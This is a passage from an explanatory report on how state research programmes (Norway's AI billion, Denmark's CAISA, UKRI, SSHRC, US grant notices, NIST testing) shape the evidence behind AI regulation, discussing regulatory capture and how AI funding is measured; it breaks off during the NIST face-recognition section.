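# Public research funding and AI regulation: how state programmes shape the evidence that rule-makers use

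## What does it mean to govern AI by funding research?

Governments fund research on artificial intelligence (AI) and also write the rules that AI companies must follow. The research they fund adds to the evidence available to rule-makers, which includes studies, data and test results. Most of this money goes through research programmes, each of which has a budget, a stated theme, rules for who may apply and a method of choosing projects. These programmes bind nobody, but they affect what a regulator can know about a technology before regulating it.

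Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, researchers at the University of Michigan, a public university, checked it against roughly 38,500 hospitalisations and found it less accurate than the company had claimed. They described their work as the first independent validation of the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. In January 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring developers who want federal certification for their health software to tell users how its predictive tools were designed, trained and tested. The department cited a growing body of peer-reviewed evidence on predictive tools in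 medicine.

Gaps in the evidence also limited the rule, and later became a reason for proposing to undo part of it. The department required disclosure but set no minimum standard for fairness, validity or safety, because experts had not agreed on how to measure those qualities. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a later proposal from the office that runs the certification programme, would remove these "model card" requirements (a model card is a standard description of a model and its performance). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* followed in 2026 and cut back the certification programme as a whole. Research funders have some influence over what happens to such disclosures, because they decide whether to pay for studies of whether they help doctors.

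### Agendas, conditions and evidence

People use "governing by funding" for several different activities. In the loosest sense, a government governs by choosing which questions researchers study. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, recount that a US national commission proposed in 2021 to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and that a Senate working group endorsed the target. A spending target leaves open the more important choice of which research to fund. The Department of Transportation has funded research into AI for traffic management, and the National Endowment for the Humanities has funded work on the ethics of AI. A country that spends heavily on the first kind of project and little on the second will learn more about what AI can do than about how it affects people.

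A government can also govern AI through the conditions it attaches to grants. In 2023 the US housing department gave public housing officials money for security cameras to reduce crime. Some recipients used the cameras to watch their tenants, in some cases with facial recognition, and to collect evidence of lease violations for evictions. The grant terms had not prohibited any of this. After members of Congress demanded action, the department banned automated surveillance in future grants.

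To find out how often agencies think of such terms in advance, Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 grant notices that non-defence agencies had posted between 2009 and 2024 for AI-related words and read the matches. They found 407 notices that funded AI work or encouraged grantees to use AI. Only nine set review criteria or conditions specific to AI. The Library of Congress, for instance, barred grantees from producing educational materials with generative AI, and a 2018 Justice Department programme required grantees to submit their prototypes for outside auditing. About 25 other notices might have been expected to include such terms because they concerned policing, education or healthcare, where federal policy demands extra checks on AI that agencies use themselves. That policy exempted grants under both the Biden and the second Trump administrations. The count excludes notices from the National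 Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the largest research funders, which post theirs elsewhere. It also excludes general data management terms that might restrain AI use in practice. Still, the results suggest that American agencies have rarely used grant terms to govern AI.

Finally, funded research can supply the facts for later rules. The Michigan study imposed no condition on Epic or any hospital. Its influence, like that of similar studies, depended on officials finding it, believing it and acting on it. This way of governing is slower and less visible than a grant condition, which anyone can read in the notice. The accusation of capture is also most damaging here, because a rule-maker may rely on distorted research without knowing it.

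### How a grant comes about

Public bodies called research councils distribute much of the public money for research, usually on the advice of expert reviewers rather than ministers. Procedures vary by country, but the outline is fairly standard.

A parliament, a ministry or the council's own board first chooses a theme, such as the effect of AI on work, and decides roughly how much money it deserves. Council staff then turn the theme into a call, the public document that invites applications. American federal agencies call theirs a notice of funding opportunity, and each one must contain a programme description, eligibility rules, review criteria and restrictions. The drafting of these documents matters. Bateyko and Levy describe a programme for laser-made indoor maps in which the funder used the description to ask applicants how they would use lasers safely, but did not mention lasers in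 the scoring section. Applicants could earn points for understanding the programme's goals, and had to work out for themselves that safety was probably one of them.

When a research council expects many applications, it often asks for a short outline first and invites only the more promising applicants to write a full proposal. Outside experts score the proposals against the published criteria. A panel then compares the scores and ranks the proposals, and the council funds them in that order until the money runs out, perhaps with some discretion to balance topics. A council can also fund a research centre for several years, as public funders in Norway and Denmark have done for AI.

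The award comes with terms on spending, data, publication and reporting. Agencies can rarely add new rules once funding begins, so omissions are hard to fix. Reporting, the last step, is often weak. Bateyko and Levy note that US agencies look harder for fraud than for poor performance, and seldom take money back from grantees who stray from the stated goals.

A commissioned study skips most of this. A ministry or regulator has a question and hires a university group or a consultancy to answer it, often within months. The answer is more likely to fit the decision at hand than council-funded research would be. But the client chooses both the question and who answers it, usually sees the draft first, and may have a contractual right to decide whether anyone else sees it.

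A state institute does the research or testing with its own staff. They can build up skill over years, and a company may trust them with confidential material that it would refuse to a university. But they are civil servants, or close to it, and their findings may embarrass the government that employs them. With a council grant, at least in principle, the minister picks the theme but doesn't influence the project or its results.

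### Why the state pays at all

AI companies already employ many researchers. The main reason for taxpayers to fund more is that the companies control the information. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that the companies facing possible regulation also generate and control the data that scientists would need to judge their products. Their staff generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need permission to publish. A firm that discovers a harm it cannot fix cheaply has a strong incentive to keep quiet, as companies in other industries have done. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists accurately predicted the rise in global temperature, and the company did not disclose the work.

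Evidence that technology companies suppress research comes mostly from leaks. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. They also reported that company lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect the privacy of minors. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the leaks as a sign of a much larger volume of suppressed research. That seems likely, but nobody can work out from leaks how much larger it is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also write that company research budgets are far larger than those of the best-funded academic laboratories, but they put no figure on the gap.

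Outside research would be worth paying for even if companies published everything, because an honest company may measure the wrong thing. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a release from the university's health policy institute, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The company had defined sepsis by billing codes, and the Michigan team thought that definition imprecise and of little use to doctors or patients. Performance also depends on where the tool is used. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. The usual accuracy score, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the model still raised many false alarms. Results varied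 so much between institutions that a hospital could not have relied on a single figure from the vendor to predict how the model would perform there.

A public grant can pay for a researcher's time, but it does not provide access to a company's systems or data. The Michigan team could test Epic's model because their own hospital ran it and held the patients' records. Researchers who want to study how a chatbot affects its users seldom have comparable access. They need either the company's cooperation or a law that compels access. A programme that secures cooperation by making companies partners may replace one kind of dependence on them with another.

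### What counts as capture

With so much information on one side, it is tempting to conclude that companies have already captured the bodies that study and regulate them. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people reach this verdict far too easily. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore be able to

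- say what the public interest was, in terms specific enough that evidence could prove them wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Pleasing industry is not enough for a rule to pass this test. Officials may have made a mistake, or the rule may serve both the public and the companies. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railways, because the new commission would in time come round to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that railways captured the commission, but it shows only that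 one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected them to. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI, that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not establish capture.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, and weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. They suspect weak capture is fairly common. A weakly captured body still does some good, so it calls for repair rather than abolition.

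The hardest part of the test is saying what the public interest was. One workable measure is what the legislature intended. According to an article in the online publication ProMarket, there are too few systematic analyses of how far industry pressure, rather than other factors, explains departures from legislative intent. By the same article's reasoning, a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise without being the result of capture. For a research programme, the equivalent measure would be the purpose stated in its founding law or call for proposals. The test could be stretched to cover governments too. Carpenter and Moss allow that interests other than industry can capture a regulator, and a ministry that pressed researchers for convenient results would look much the same. One difficulty is that the ministry may also have written the statement of purpose against which it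 would be judged.

Such a strict test will miss some cases, as Carpenter and Moss concede. Engstrom (2013) describes newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators gradually come to think like the industry they oversee. This may happen without intent, or at least without intent that anyone could prove. Research seems especially exposed to it because scientists in companies and universities share training, conferences and a sense of which problems are interesting. It still seems right to demand proof of intent before accusing anyone of capture, but a programme may have produced lopsided evidence even if nobody can prove intent.

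The idea of information capture helps explain some of these cases. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) used the term for gaining control over a regulatory decision through an excess of information and the work of processing it. American agencies must consider everything that participants submit, and almost nothing obliges participants to be brief. Well-funded parties send comments, memoranda and petitions throughout the making of a rule. Poorer groups cannot keep up with the reading and drop out, so overstretched officials are left with one side's account of a technical subject. Wagner developed the argument from pollution rules. Unlike Carpenter and Moss, she does not require intent. The process can favour those with resources even when none of them is trying to manipulate it, and even when officials are determined to resist.

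The regulators Wagner described had too much information. AI regulators often also have too little, because companies own the data that regulators most need. In the AI debate, information capture therefore has to cover the ownership of information as well as its volume and complexity. If a company withholds data to shift a rule and succeeds, the case may also meet Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. A regulator has a serious problem when a company owns the data and nobody else can check its claims, but that alone is not yet capture in their sense.

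An interested party, whether a company or a ministry, can try to influence a research programme at any of these points:

- Theme. It can press for money to go to the uses of AI and away from its harms, or to the behaviour of users and away from the design of products.
- Call. It can seek eligibility rules that favour its allies, or a requirement that every project include a company.
- Selection. It can look for friendly reviewers, or co-fund the programme and back scientists whose honest methods already tend to suit it, a bias known as industrial selection.
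- Data. A company can grant access to its data and models, restrict it or withdraw it halfway through a project.
- Publication. A partner or a paying ministry can claim the right to review results, delay them or stop them.
- Use. Lobbyists and officials can choose which findings go into the impact assessment, the official document that sets out a proposed rule's expected costs and benefits and the evidence for them.

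## What do national programmes pay for, and on what terms?

Norway's AI programme is good to examine in detail because its research council has published documents from almost every stage, from the early advice to the minutes of the meeting where most applicants were rejected. Denmark, the United Kingdom and Canada have spent money for similar purposes under quite different arrangements.

### Norway's AI billion

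In the summer of 2023 the Norwegian government set aside at least NOK 1 billion (roughly €85 million) for research on AI over five years. Its three aims, which became the programme's "tracks", were to learn more about how AI affects society, to advance the technology, and to encourage innovation in companies and public services. According to the Research Council of Norway's press release *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024), the council's board decided to spend most of the money, up to NOK 850 million, on four to six research centres. The rest could go to research schools or international cooperation, for example.

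The council also took advice from a group of thirteen experts. Their first paper, *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen* (Research Council of Norway, November 2023), lists many things that Norway needed to know about AI's effects. The list covers trust in institutions, discrimination, job creation and loss, children's schooling and the regulation of technology. The experts warned that the billion would not fund much by itself and should set a direction for other funders. They left large computing facilities and most single-industry projects to other budgets.

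Two of the thirteen advisers, Arnoldo Frigessi and Signe Riemer-Sørensen, later led or co-led centres that won funding. A third, Olav Lysne, was the contact person for a proposed centre on AI safety and security that did not win any, so advising the council did not guarantee success. In a small country, the best advisers are often the most likely applicants. Even so, future applicants helped to describe what the programme should look for.

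### The terms of the call

In its call for full applications, *Research Centres for Artificial Intelligence (AI Centres)* (2024), the council offered each centre between NOK 75 million and NOK 200 million for five years. Only approved Norwegian research organisations could apply. Each applicant had to bring in other Norwegian research organisations, at least one research group from abroad, and several "user partners", which are companies, public agencies or other bodies that are not research organisations. The council wanted user partners to contribute practical experience and keep the centre working on real problems. Every centre also had to combine technology with the social sciences or the humanities.

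Each centre had to cover at least two of the three tracks. Social scientists who wanted to study the consequences of AI therefore had to add work on technology or innovation. Engineers could choose technology and innovation and leave out the consequences track, provided that someone from the social sciences or humanities took part. The council expected the winning centres to cover all three tracks between them, but it did not reserve money for any one track.

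The council would pay up to the full costs of public bodies and up to half the costs of small and medium-sized companies, while large companies had to pay their own. The call listed no separate rate for charities or trade unions. Refusing to pay large companies keeps research money from subsidising firms that can easily afford to take part. A large company will then join only if it expects the results, contacts or influence to be worth what it spends. The research may cost taxpayers less as a result, but the companies that take part will tend to be those with the most at stake.

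Partners also help to run the centres. Each centre needed a board that represented its partners well and gave them real influence, with a chair from one of the partner organisations. Universities count as partners too, so this does not hand control to companies. But the call set no minimum number of seats for researchers, and it only encouraged centres to set up a reference group for other people with an interest in the work. By Carpenter and Moss's test, a company that uses its seat on such a board is not engaging in capture, because the funder invited it to take part. It is more useful to ask whether the invitation serves the programme's purpose.

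However, all the partners had to sign a collaboration agreement that protected the integrity and independence of the research. The agreement also had to prevent companies from receiving hidden subsidies through the universities, because Norway follows European rules on state aid. Under those rules, the council could fund the universities only for independent research outside their commercial activities. The council therefore has a legal reason, as well as a scientific one, to care about independence.

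The call also required immediate open access to scientific articles and a data management plan. It left the question of whether a partner may see a draft before publication, or ask for a delay, to the collaboration agreement and the council's general conditions. Anyone assessing a Norwegian AI centre's independence would therefore have to start with its collaboration agreement.

### From 122 outlines to six centres

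Research groups submitted 122 outlines in June 2024. The research minister at the time called the response overwhelming in the Research Council of Norway's *Hard konkurranse om KI-milliarden* (2024). By January 2025, the outlines had led to 50 full applications involving more than 600 organisations.

Expert panels graded each application on the quality of the research, its likely impact and the plan for carrying it out. Council staff then graded its relevance to the call. The published criteria reward work that helps Norwegian business create value or improves the public sector, and work that addresses important challenges for society. None of them mentions regulation. Because so many organisations were bidding, the council was short of disinterested reviewers in Norway. The Research Council of Norway's list of the experts it used, *Fageksperter brukt i 2025 til utlysningen Forskningssentre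 for kunstig intelligens (KI-senter)* (2025), includes people from Sweden, Germany, Spain and Ireland. Applicants could suggest up to three reviewers, but the council did not have to use them.

In April 2025 the Research Council of Norway's board for enabling technologies met online for an hour and a half to decide which applications would go through to interview. The minutes, *Porteføljestyret for muliggjørende teknologier, møte 3/25* (2025), record that the board rejected 31 applications because they had a grade of 4 or lower on at least one criterion. The other 19 had 5 or higher on every criterion and went through. Seven of the nine regular members present had conflicts of interest. They stayed for the rejections, which followed automatically from the grades, and left before the board discussed the remaining applications. Six substitutes took their place. Officials from the digitalisation,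 defence and justice ministries attended as observers.

The board's chair, Pinar Heggernes, was one of the seven who left. She was also pro-rector of the University of Bergen, which had submitted six applications. The council handled the conflict openly and apparently followed its rules. But the same board had also been responsible for shaping the call in spring 2024. No one had applied yet, so members had no applications to step aside from, although it was easy to guess which universities would apply. Conflict-of-interest rules do little about this kind of influence, which may matter more than a vote on a single bid because the call determines what sort of bid can win.

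After the interviews, the Research Council of Norway chose six centres in June 2025. The council's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* announced up to NOK 200 million for each. Funding all six at that maximum would cost NOK 1.2 billion, but the council had planned for NOK 850 million, so the maximum is a poor guide to what each centre receives.

| Centre | Led from | Subject | Some of its user partners |
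|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI | University of Oslo | Accurate, interpretable and fair AI for policy, health and justice | Equinor, the bank DNB, the tax and police authorities |
| Center for AI & Creativity | University of Oslo | AI in creative work, including copyright and regulation | The broadcaster NRK, the music rights society TONO, the National Museum |
| AI Centre for the Empowerment of Human Learning | University of Bergen and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) | How people and machines learn together | The quiz company Kahoot!, the software firm Visma Flyt, county authorities |
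| Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI | NTNU | Robots with built-in AI | The defence company Kongsberg, Maritime Robotics, the national rescue service |
| Norwegian Centre for Sustainable, Risk-averse and Ethical AI | The research institute Simula | Energy use, risk, ethics and robustness of AI models | Norway's central bank, the energy analysts Rystad |
| Norwegian Centre on AI for Decisions | NTNU and the research institute SINTEF | Decision support in industry and critical infrastructure | Equinor, the oil company Aker BP, Microsoft Norway, St. Olav's Hospital |

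Most of the companies in these centres use AI rather than sell it. Of the large American AI suppliers, only Microsoft appears among the named partners, and only in the centre on decisions, which has more than 50 user partners. This changes the likely direction of any bias. An oil company or a bank has little reason to protect the reputation of another company's chatbot, and may welcome an independent test of a product it is considering buying. It has more reason to prefer research on how to use AI over research on whether its own uses harm workers or customers.

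### Partners in trustworthy AI

A single centre can bring together many interests. The corporate partners of the Centre for Trustworthy AI include the energy producers Equinor and Statkraft, the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro, Kongsberg Maritime, the certification company DNV, the engineering group ABB, the insurer Gjensidige, and the banks DNB and Sparebanken Møre. Its public partners include the tax administration, the welfare agency NAV, the courts administration, the police and immigration directorates, the public health institute, the roads administration and the digitalisation agency. Standards Norway, the national standards body, is also a partner.

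The agencies are valuable partners for a centre that studies fairness in public decisions because they hold the case records and run the systems that researchers need to see, as the Michigan hospital did with Epic's sepsis model. But the centre's findings could also harm them. If it found that a welfare or immigration system treated some groups unfairly, the agency responsible might be one of its partners and might have a voice on its board. Standards often set out in technical detail what a law requires only in general terms, so the standards body could write a finding from the centre into a standard without it going through a legislature.

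Nkom, the national communications authority, is also a partner. If it supervised AI companies under Norway's version of the EU's AI Act, the centre's companies would be sharing a research project with their own regulator, but the council's partner list does not include Nkom's duties under the Act. Nkom's membership does show that at least one regulator has direct access to the research and regular contact with companies there, though which side benefits more depends on what they do together.

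### The centre that Norway did not fund

One applicant, the Institute for Social Research, had proposed SESAM, whose name comes from the Norwegian for "centre for societal consequences of artificial intelligence". Its outline appears in the Research Council of Norway's *KI-senterskisser* (2024), which collects all 122 outlines. SESAM would have studied how AI affects democracy, public administration, working life and education, and civil society. It also offered technological solutions for fair and transparent AI, which would have helped it meet the two-track rule.

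SESAM's partners differed from those of most winners. They included the data protection authority, the equality and anti-discrimination ombud, the trade union confederation LO and the employers' association Spekter. The outline named no individual company. These partners represent people on whom AI is used, or enforce the law on their behalf, and few such groups are among the named partners of the six winning centres.

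SESAM passed the outline stage, since it appears in the Research Council of Norway's *50 søknader om å bli nasjonalt senter på kunstig intelligens*, a list of the full applications. It almost certainly reached the interviews too. The University of Bergen's *UiB AI Årsrapport 2024, og om status for KI-sentre* (2025) counts the 19 finalists by host, and the Institute for Social Research's only application was among them. If that application was SESAM, reviewers and staff had given it at least a 5 on every criterion, and it lost in the final round.

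This is limited evidence, because thirteen finalists lost, including a centre for climate research with AI. The University of Bergen's *Four UiB candidates shortlisted in the AI centre competition* describes two other losing bids with strong social themes, one on automated decisions that lack human judgement and the other on AI in local democracy. The winners will also study some of AI's effects. The Oslo centre on trustworthy AI promised in its outline to cover all three tracks, with lawyers, criminologists and philosophers on the team, and the creativity centre will look at copyright.

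Still, Norway ended up with no centre devoted mainly to studying AI's effects on society at large, though this was the first of the three aims the council had listed. The selection process could have produced this result without anyone intending it. The two-track rule favoured mixed centres, the grades rewarded value for business and the public sector, and a large group of partners with their own money makes an application look solid. Research on how to govern AI did no better. One outline, for a Centre for AI Policy at the University of Oslo, proposed to study the effects of policies such as the AI Act, but none of the 50 applications has that name.

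Ministers nevertheless expect the six centres to advise them. Sigrun Aasland, the research minister, opened the centre on decisions in January 2026 with a speech at the offices of Equinor, one of its partners. She told the researchers that they would become "an important adviser to the Norwegian authorities" (Aasland, 2026, *Tale på åpning av KI-senteret AID, Norwegian Centre on AI for decisions*). The call for centres had not listed advising the government among their tasks. Ministers who want advice on how AI affects jobs or elections will have to get much of it from centres that applied to do other work.

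### Denmark's centre for AI in society

Denmark has funded the kind of centre that SESAM wanted to be, on a smaller budget. The National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society (CAISA) opened in May 2025 with DKK 50.7 million (about €6.8 million) for three years. The money came from the Ministry for Digital Affairs and from the Danish parliament's research reserve, which the political parties share out each year. CAISA is a consortium of five universities, according to the University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen*. One of its first projects looks at how Danes use generative AI in everyday life and what they think of public institutions that use it.

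CAISA was meant to give advice from the start. A University of Copenhagen document describes it as advising decision-makers on the responsible development and use of AI. The centre has promised to publish short briefs on its findings while long projects are still under way. Its director, Rebecca Adler-Nissen, told the University Post that many officials and business people have no time to read academic articles, or do not always understand them. CAISA's researchers therefore also meet companies and officials from ministries, regions and municipalities to work through particular problems.

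This should make the research more useful to people who write rules, and probably quicker to reach them. But a brief has disadvantages as evidence. It appears early, leaves out much of the detail that another researcher would need to check it, and is easier for a ministry to quote selectively. CAISA also gets part of its money from a ministry that it may have to criticise, on a grant that lasts only three years. Adler-Nissen has worked for both the foreign ministry and the Confederation of Danish Industry. This experience may help her reach both audiences, and is no sign that either organisation controls the centre.

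In November 2025 the parties behind the research reserve gave CAISA another DKK 45 million, this time for work with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. The University of Copenhagen's *CAISA receives large-scale funding for collaboration on infrastructure and research* (2025) describes two linked projects. One will modernise the office's computing facilities so that researchers can use a secure system to train large AI models on register data, the records that Danish authorities keep on the whole population. The other will study how to use algorithms responsibly and explore a platform for checking whether algorithms used in Denmark meet basic requirements such as equal treatment and transparency. The researchers also want to know whether an algorithm keeps working well after an organisation starts using it.

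This grant pays for access to data, unlike an ordinary grant. With good registers, a researcher might track people's jobs and incomes after their employers adopt AI, without asking an AI company for anything. But registers do not record how a company trained its chatbot or what people type into it.

The two countries also choose their centres differently. Norway held an open competition and published the grades it required. In Denmark, the parties awarded the DKK 45 million to a named centre as part of their annual agreement on the research reserve. A direct award is quicker, and it lets parliament fill a gap that a competition might leave open, as Norway's did. It also gives politicians more say in who does the research, which research councils exist partly to avoid.

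### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom sends most of its AI research money through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which combines seven research councils with a university funding body and an innovation agency. In February 2026 UKRI published a framework for AI that commits more than £1.6 billion to the field. It has six priorities:

- developing AI technology;
- using AI in research;
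- training people in AI skills;
- getting companies and public services to adopt AI;
- responsible and trustworthy AI;
- data and computing facilities.

Under its responsible AI priority, UKRI wants its research to give policy and regulation a stronger evidence base by 2031. It plans to bring researchers, regulators and organisations that use AI together in the same funding programmes, and to support research on social measures as well as technical ones. The framework does not divide the £1.6 billion among the six priorities, so outsiders cannot check how much is budgeted for this one. UKRI also aims to help British AI companies grow into national champions and to attract leading AI laboratories to the country. A funder can honestly pursue both better evidence for regulation and the growth of industry, but it will sometimes pay for research that embarrasses companies it has helped to build.

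UKRI already has a programme in this area, Responsible AI UK, a £31 million network that funds research on subjects such as AI in policing, health and education. Its chief executive is at the University of Southampton. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, one of UKRI's seven councils, runs another, BRAID, which brings the arts and humanities into work on AI ethics. Testing the most advanced models is mainly the job of the UK AI Security Institute, a state institute outside UKRI.

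In its annual report, RAi UK (2025), Responsible AI UK counts 157 publications and 36 cases of influence on policy, and says that three quarters of its policy work in 2024–25 concerned UK national policy. Its researchers answered government consultations on copyright and on a tool to help companies manage AI. One researcher, Sarah Kiden, gave oral evidence in October 2025 to a parliamentary committee looking at human rights and the regulation of AI. The network also reports contact with 236 companies, 35 government agencies and 37 non-governmental organisations.

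The consultations and the hearing are easy to verify. The 36 cases of influence are harder to interpret because they come from Researchfish, a system in which researchers report the results of their own grants. Researchers have a strong incentive to count a meeting with officials as influence, and funders have little reason to object. The figure may be fair, but it measures how often researchers believe they influenced policy, and civil servants might give a different number. The network's contact with companies is equally hard to judge, since a company's involvement could range from co-authorship to being on the guest list for a workshop.

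Canada has relied less on special centres for its social research on AI. In its 2026 national strategy, AI for All, the government promises both wide adoption and responsible governance. The Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) presents its grants as essential to those aims. SSHRC reports in *Insight on Canadian priorities* (2026) that it awarded more than C$115 million to AI-related projects between 2020 and 2024. These awards predate the strategy, so the total is not a budget for it.

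SSHRC supports this work through its core programmes and international partnerships, and many of the projects it describes study the effects of AI. Arif Jetha at the University of Toronto leads a partnership on how AI changes job quality. Sean O'Brady at McMaster University studies customer service workers whose managers use automated systems. Maryam Firoozi at Carleton University examines whether companies are open about the AI they use and its risks. Qianru Qi at the University of Ottawa studies the responsible use of AI in finance and insurance, working with FINTRAC, the government agency that collects and analyses reports on suspicious financial transactions.

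Other grants help organisations to adopt AI. Noah Castelo at the University of Alberta studies what makes people trust AI at work, partly so that businesses can introduce it more successfully. His findings could help to protect workers or to overcome their objections. SSHRC's C$115 million therefore covers social research related to AI, only some of which studies AI's effects. Funding many separate projects gives researchers more freedom to choose their questions than a centre with 50 partners would, but it may leave nobody responsible for putting the results together for a minister.

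### How much goes to studying AI's effects?

People who work on the consequences of AI tend to believe that they get a small share of public AI money. In slides for its research committee, the University of Bergen (2024) described the consequences track as a field that had received little research money, including from the EU. This impression may well be right, but the share is hard to calculate because somebody has to decide which grants are about AI and which of those are about its effects.

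Analysts usually take the first step by searching for words in the titles and summaries of grants. They draw up a list of terms, such as "machine learning", and a computer picks out the projects whose descriptions contain them. The analysts then add up the awards. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a trial of this approach under the name Fundstat. According to *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), it used text mining to find AI-related projects in 13 databases of government-funded research from eight OECD countries and the EU.

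The result depends heavily on the list of search terms. Adding terms finds more projects but also brings in unrelated ones, such as a biologist's grant on neural networks in the brains of fish. A sociologist who studies how welfare officers follow a computer's advice might not use any of the terms. Warso and Keseru point out that funders used to describe much of this work by its method, such as computer vision or natural language processing, but have increasingly called it AI since the early 2020s. Some of the apparent growth in AI research could therefore come from relabelling.

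Even a perfect list of AI grants would not show which ones fund research on effects. Someone has to judge what each project is for, and the terms used to describe projects are ambiguous. "Trustworthy AI" can mean a study of whether patients come to harm, or a mathematical technique for making a model less sensitive to noise. Bateyko and Levy read their 407 American grant notices themselves, which is hard to do with many thousands of grants. A language model could now do most of the reading cheaply, but it could not settle how to treat a Norwegian centre that spends part of its budget on law and philosophy and the rest on algorithms. Depending on the rule, the analyst could count all of that centre's money as research on effects, none of it, or a fraction that only the centre knows.

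To examine the purpose of EU funding, Eticas, a research organisation, studied calls for proposals, rather than grants, in the EU's research programmes from 2007 to 2020. *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI*, a summary by the European AI & Society Fund, which commissioned the study, reports that only 30.3% of AI-related calls mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. More than 20% of the calls involving AI were for purely technological development with no clear area of application. Universities and research organisations received 73% of the available money, and companies were underrepresented. Eticas also found that the EU mostly checked whether grantees had fulfilled their contracts and did not evaluate what its AI projects had done for society or the economy.

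The 30.3% for the social side of AI is a share of calls, not of EU money, and calls differ enormously in size. A call can also mention privacy in one line and then fund a project that never studies it. The figure therefore probably overstates how much attention the calls gave to effects, though a few large grants for social research could make the share of money higher. The period ended before ChatGPT was released and before the EU passed the AI Act. The finding about evaluation seems more important, since a funder that doesn't ask what its projects achieved cannot know whether they helped anyone write a better rule. The fund also recommends giving civil society groups a say in funding, but it supports such groups itself, so it has an interest in that recommendation. Eticas published its data, so others can check the counts.

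In a June 2026 report for the think tank Open Future, Warso and Keseru mapped the channels through which the EU now funds AI. Much of the money in those channels is hard to identify because the EU has no consistent way of tagging AI spending. Horizon Europe, the main research programme, treats AI as a theme across many of its parts and has no budget line for it. The Digital Europe Programme does have an objective for AI. The funds for poorer regions have no spending code for AI, so an AI project there is recorded under a general category such as digital innovation. The EU's pandemic recovery fund pays national treasuries when they reach agreed milestones and does not pay for individual projects.

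Headline figures are even less useful for working out what programmes pay for. In 2018 the European Commission planned to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from Horizon Europe and Digital Europe between 2021 and 2027. In February 2025 it announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including €150 billion pledged by companies and investors. Warso and Keseru warn that such announcements often mix money already spent with commitments and hopes. They left out national budgets and did not try to estimate how much goes to research on AI's effects. Their report shows why the EU's published data are not enough for a reliable estimate.

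The share of EU AI funding that goes to research on the effects of AI also depends on what counts as AI funding. The total now includes supercomputers, loan guarantees and stakes in start-ups. Such research would look tiny against that total, even if it received a respectable share of research grants. People can therefore make the share look smaller or larger by choosing whether to count items such as supercomputers. Research grants seem the better basis for judging what regulators are likely to learn, since a loan guarantee to a start-up doesn't fund a study of its customers.

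A funder could get a usable figure for its spending on research into AI's effects on society by asking its grantees, without any text mining. The Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative* already directs readers to a public database of all the AI projects that the council or the EU has funded in Norway. The council also requires each of the six centres to report its costs every year. If it asked them to divide those costs among the three tracks, it would soon know how much of Norway's AI billion had gone to that research.

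## What changes when the state does the research itself?

Most of the money described so far goes to universities and research institutes. The staff of a state institute can sometimes do what grant-holders cannot, such as testing an AI model before its release or using government records that no university could get. They can also repeat a measurement for decades, long after a typical grant would have ended. But the institute depends on ministers for its budget. It also needs companies' permission to test their products, unless a law requires them to allow it.

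### Face recognition tests at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests face recognition software. The programme goes back to 1999, according to NIST's list of its reports. Developers send in their algorithms, and NIST measures what the algorithms do without looking inside them. It runs them on photographs that the developers never see, so nobody can tune an algorithm to the test. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide presentation by the leader of the tests, describes them as free, open to developers worldwide and designed to protect trade secrets.

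Developers take part in NIST's tests because a good result helps them sell. In August 2026 the French company Idemia advertised that it had placed first in most scenarios in one NIST test (SecurityWorldMarket, *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, 2026). NIST therefore gets access without needing a legal power to demand it. This arrangement might not work for a test that could only embarrass the companies.

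NIST published its most influential study of bias in face recognition in December 2019. Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to score how similar the faces are. The system's owner chooses a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, while a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. In a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, a false negative is a nuisance and a false positive lets in an impostor. In a one-to-many search, where police or border officials look for a face in a large database, a false positive can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

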